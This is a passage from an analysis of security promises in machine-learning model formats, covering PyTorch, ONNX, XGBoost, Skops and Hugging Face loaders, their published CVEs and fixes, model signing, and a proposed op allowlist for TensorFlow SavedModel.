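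Three months later, Zhou received credit for a bug of the kind they had warned about. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted mode did not check some instructions properly and did not check whether a tensor's stated size matched its data. A malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt memory and perhaps run code. PyTorch's developers fixed the bug in version 2.10.0, even though they had never promised to rule out such errors. The flaw has a CVE, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two of the Linux distribution's older PyTorch packages as still vulnerable.

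It isn't clear how much PyTorch now promises. Its developers warn users never to use *torch.load* on data from an untrusted source, although the function's default mode exists mainly to make that less dangerous. They fix the mode when it fails but don't advise anyone to rely on it.

### A fixed set of operators

ONNX allows only predefined operators, so a stranger could save a model that computes y = 5x by multiplication, but could not add a standard operator that writes a file called note.txt.

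Digregorio and colleagues found no explicit security promise in ONNX's documentation. The developers of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, nevertheless call ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving their models. An attacker could still use an ONNX file to compromise a system, but would need to find a bug in an operator or in the software that reads the file.

In exchange, users lose flexibility. Converting a scikit-learn model to ONNX keeps the computation and the learned values but discards the original Python object. Scikit-learn's developers recommend the format only for making predictions, and many of their model types can't be converted. Users can add operators from outside libraries, but then they have to trust those libraries too.

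XGBoost, a library that builds models from many decision trees, can restrict its files even more. All its models have the same basic structure, so its JSON format needs no executable code. XGBoost's developers do not advertise this as a security feature. They recommend pickle for keeping certain training settings, for example to continue training on several machines, which brings back the risk of running arbitrary code.

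### Types that the user approves

Skops is designed to save complete scikit-learn models without limiting them so severely. A Skops file lists the Python types needed to rebuild the model. Skops accepts the types its developers trust, but it does not load the file until the user has reviewed and approved any others. The developers warn that the library is still in development and may have unresolved security problems.

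This requires users to recognise dangerous types and Skops to load only what they approved. In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found three ways in which Skops could load something users had not approved.

| CVE | What the user would expect | What Skops did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54413 | The file needs only a harmless type, such as an integer | Let the file reach other Python objects through a field it didn't show the user | Version 0.12.0 shows that field |
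| CVE-2025-54412 | A function comes from the module shown in the list | Ignored the module's name and used a different module | Version 0.12.0 checks the name |
| CVE-2025-54886 | Skops checks any model it loads | Loaded some files as unrestricted pickles when creating a model's description page | Version 0.13.0 requires explicit permission |

All three flaws could allow arbitrary code execution, with severity scores from 8.4 to 8.7. Skops's maintainers worked with the researchers to fix them. The list is now more accurate, but the user still has to judge whether an unfamiliar type is safe. That judgment may be harder than deciding whether to trust the model's author, because it requires knowing what the type can do.

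### Consent before remote code runs

Hugging Face's Transformers library includes code for many common model designs, so users need `trust_remote_code` only for models that come with their own Python code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Someone who never sets the option can therefore use most of the hub, but may have to wait for Transformers to support new designs.

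The option offers no protection once the user agrees, because the code then runs with the user's full permissions. But the promise not to run it without consent is clear enough for researchers to test.

In 2026, researchers at Zafran Security found that Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media, had broken this promise. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). An attacker could exploit any difference between the two.

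- **CVE-2026-44827:** When the user had not chosen a custom file, Diffusers still looked for one under a default name, which the check ignored.
- **CVE-2026-45804:** An attacker could change the repository between two downloads, in a gap of about 0.3 seconds.
- **CVE-2026-44513:** This covers three more variants, including one that avoided the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March. Hugging Face released a fix for all the flaws on 1 May, 43 days later, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The CVEs appeared in May, and Zafran published its research in July.

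A less serious failure in Transformers became public in September. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a Python file from a model's repository before asking for consent. If the user refused, Transformers did not run the file but left it on disk. CERT/CC warned that the library might later run it while loading a trusted model. When CERT/CC published its note on 1 September, it had received no statement from Hugging Face and knew of no patch.

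### What a promise changes

The Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-80047, resembles the version of the y = 5x model that writes note.txt, because both leave the user with a file they did not ask for. CERT/CC could call the Transformers flaw a vulnerability because the library was supposed to get the user's permission first, and CERT/CC described the flaw as violating a "security contract". TensorFlow's maintainers have made no such promise about graphs.

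The `weights_only`, Skops, Diffusers and Transformers cases include nine CVEs. Developers fixed eight, and the one in Transformers had no known patch on 1 September. This is a small selection, but it suggests that a stated security promise gives researchers something to test and developers a reason to fix the flaws they find. TensorFlow has no similar record for malicious graphs, because it doesn't promise that a graph can't steal files.

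However, a CVE doesn't guarantee a quick fix. The PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes a flaw in a separate PyTorch loader, for the pt2 format, and states that the project had been told about it but had not yet responded.

People may also rely on a promise before anyone has tested it properly. Zhou and Song say the security of `weights_only` went unchallenged for years. During that time, users who followed PyTorch's advice were exposed to the TorchScript attack. A project that makes such a promise therefore needs to state the promise's limits and keep enough developers to maintain it.

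### What a signature proves

Signing helps users check where a model came from, but it doesn't change what the model can do. The publisher's software computes a hash of the model's files, a short value that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them, and signs the hash with a private key. The user's software can then check the files and the signature with the matching public key.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) considers signing for models. A valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is harmless. The file-writing y = 5x model would still write the file if its author signed it.

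Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways for an attacker to distribute a malicious model, and signing would help with some more than others:

- **Changing a model during download or in the user's cache:** The signature would no longer match, so software that checked it before loading would detect the change.
- **Taking over a trusted publisher's account:** A signature would help only if the attacker did not also have the publisher's key.
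- **Publishing an altered copy under another name:** The attacker could sign the copy, so the user would have to notice that the signer was not the original publisher.

A SavedModel's `fingerprint.pb` file contains hashes but is no substitute for a signature, because someone who alters the model can also replace the hashes.

Signing would still make TensorFlow's policy easier to follow. The policy tells users to treat models differently depending on whether they trust the source, and a signature helps them identify that source. Signing would help a company that runs models from a few known publishers more than it would help someone trying a stranger's model.

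### A restricted loading mode for SavedModel

TensorFlow's maintainers could combine some of these ideas in an optional mode that loads a SavedModel only if every op is on an approved list. In 2019, they called such a list a "common solution", though they accepted only that it was possible in theory. The table is a sketch of what this mode would need to exclude, based on what the ops do.

| Excluded ops | Reason | Legitimate models that would fail |
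|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing or listing files | They could expose or change the user's files | Text models that read a vocabulary file; models that load their own data |
| Contacting other machines | They could send out private data | Models split across several computers |
| Printing, logging and debugging | Some can write files or send data | Models with debugging ops left in |
| Ops from add-on libraries | TensorFlow's maintainers don't control their kernels | Text models that use an add-on to split text into tokens |
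| Decoding JPEG, video and other formats outside the policy's safe list | The maintainers recommend a sandbox for these formats | Classifiers that accept JPEG files directly |

An ordinary image classifier that takes an array of colour values and returns a category could still work, and the original y = 5x model could too, but the version that writes note.txt could not. The mode would also reject the version with a `write_log` switch, even with the switch off, because a different checkpoint could turn it on. To catch this, the loader would have to check every branch, loop and nested function, as well as any ops that run during loading.

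TensorFlow normally uses a file-reading op to restore the variables of even harmless models, so the loader would have to read the `variables/` folder itself instead of using a path set by the graph. It could also read vocabulary files in `assets/` and pass their contents to the graph, which would allow many of the text models in the table to work. Developers could move file access and image decoding for other models into separate code, but users would then have to trust that code, as they do with PyTorch's weights-only files.

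The maintainers should approve ops individually rather than ban the ones known to be dangerous. If they forgot to approve a harmless op, a legitimate model would fail to load and its author could ask them to add it, whereas an attacker could use any dangerous op they forgot to ban. The searches for hidden capabilities in TensorFlow's functions show how easily the maintainers could miss a dangerous op.

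There is little evidence about how many models would fail. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found 35 uses of file-access and similar ops, in at most about 0.2% of the TensorFlow models they scanned. But their search left out some items in the table, such as add-on ops and JPEG decoding, so the share that would fail is probably higher.

The mode should allow loops, because banning them would break many models that process sequences. It then could not guarantee that a model would ever finish or that it would not run out of memory. PyTorch's developers also exclude denial of service from their promise, and users can set their own limits on time and memory.

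Memory errors are a harder problem, because even an op that seems obviously safe to approve, such as `QuantizeAndDequantize`, can have them. If the maintainers promised to contain untrusted graphs, they could no longer dismiss such a bug by saying that the attacker already controls the graph.

The maintainers would therefore need to return to their older, broader rule, at least for the approved ops. If they approved 200, they would have far fewer to defend than TensorFlow's thousand or more, but users would still be exposed to any bugs the maintainers missed. Users would still need a sandbox for models from strangers.
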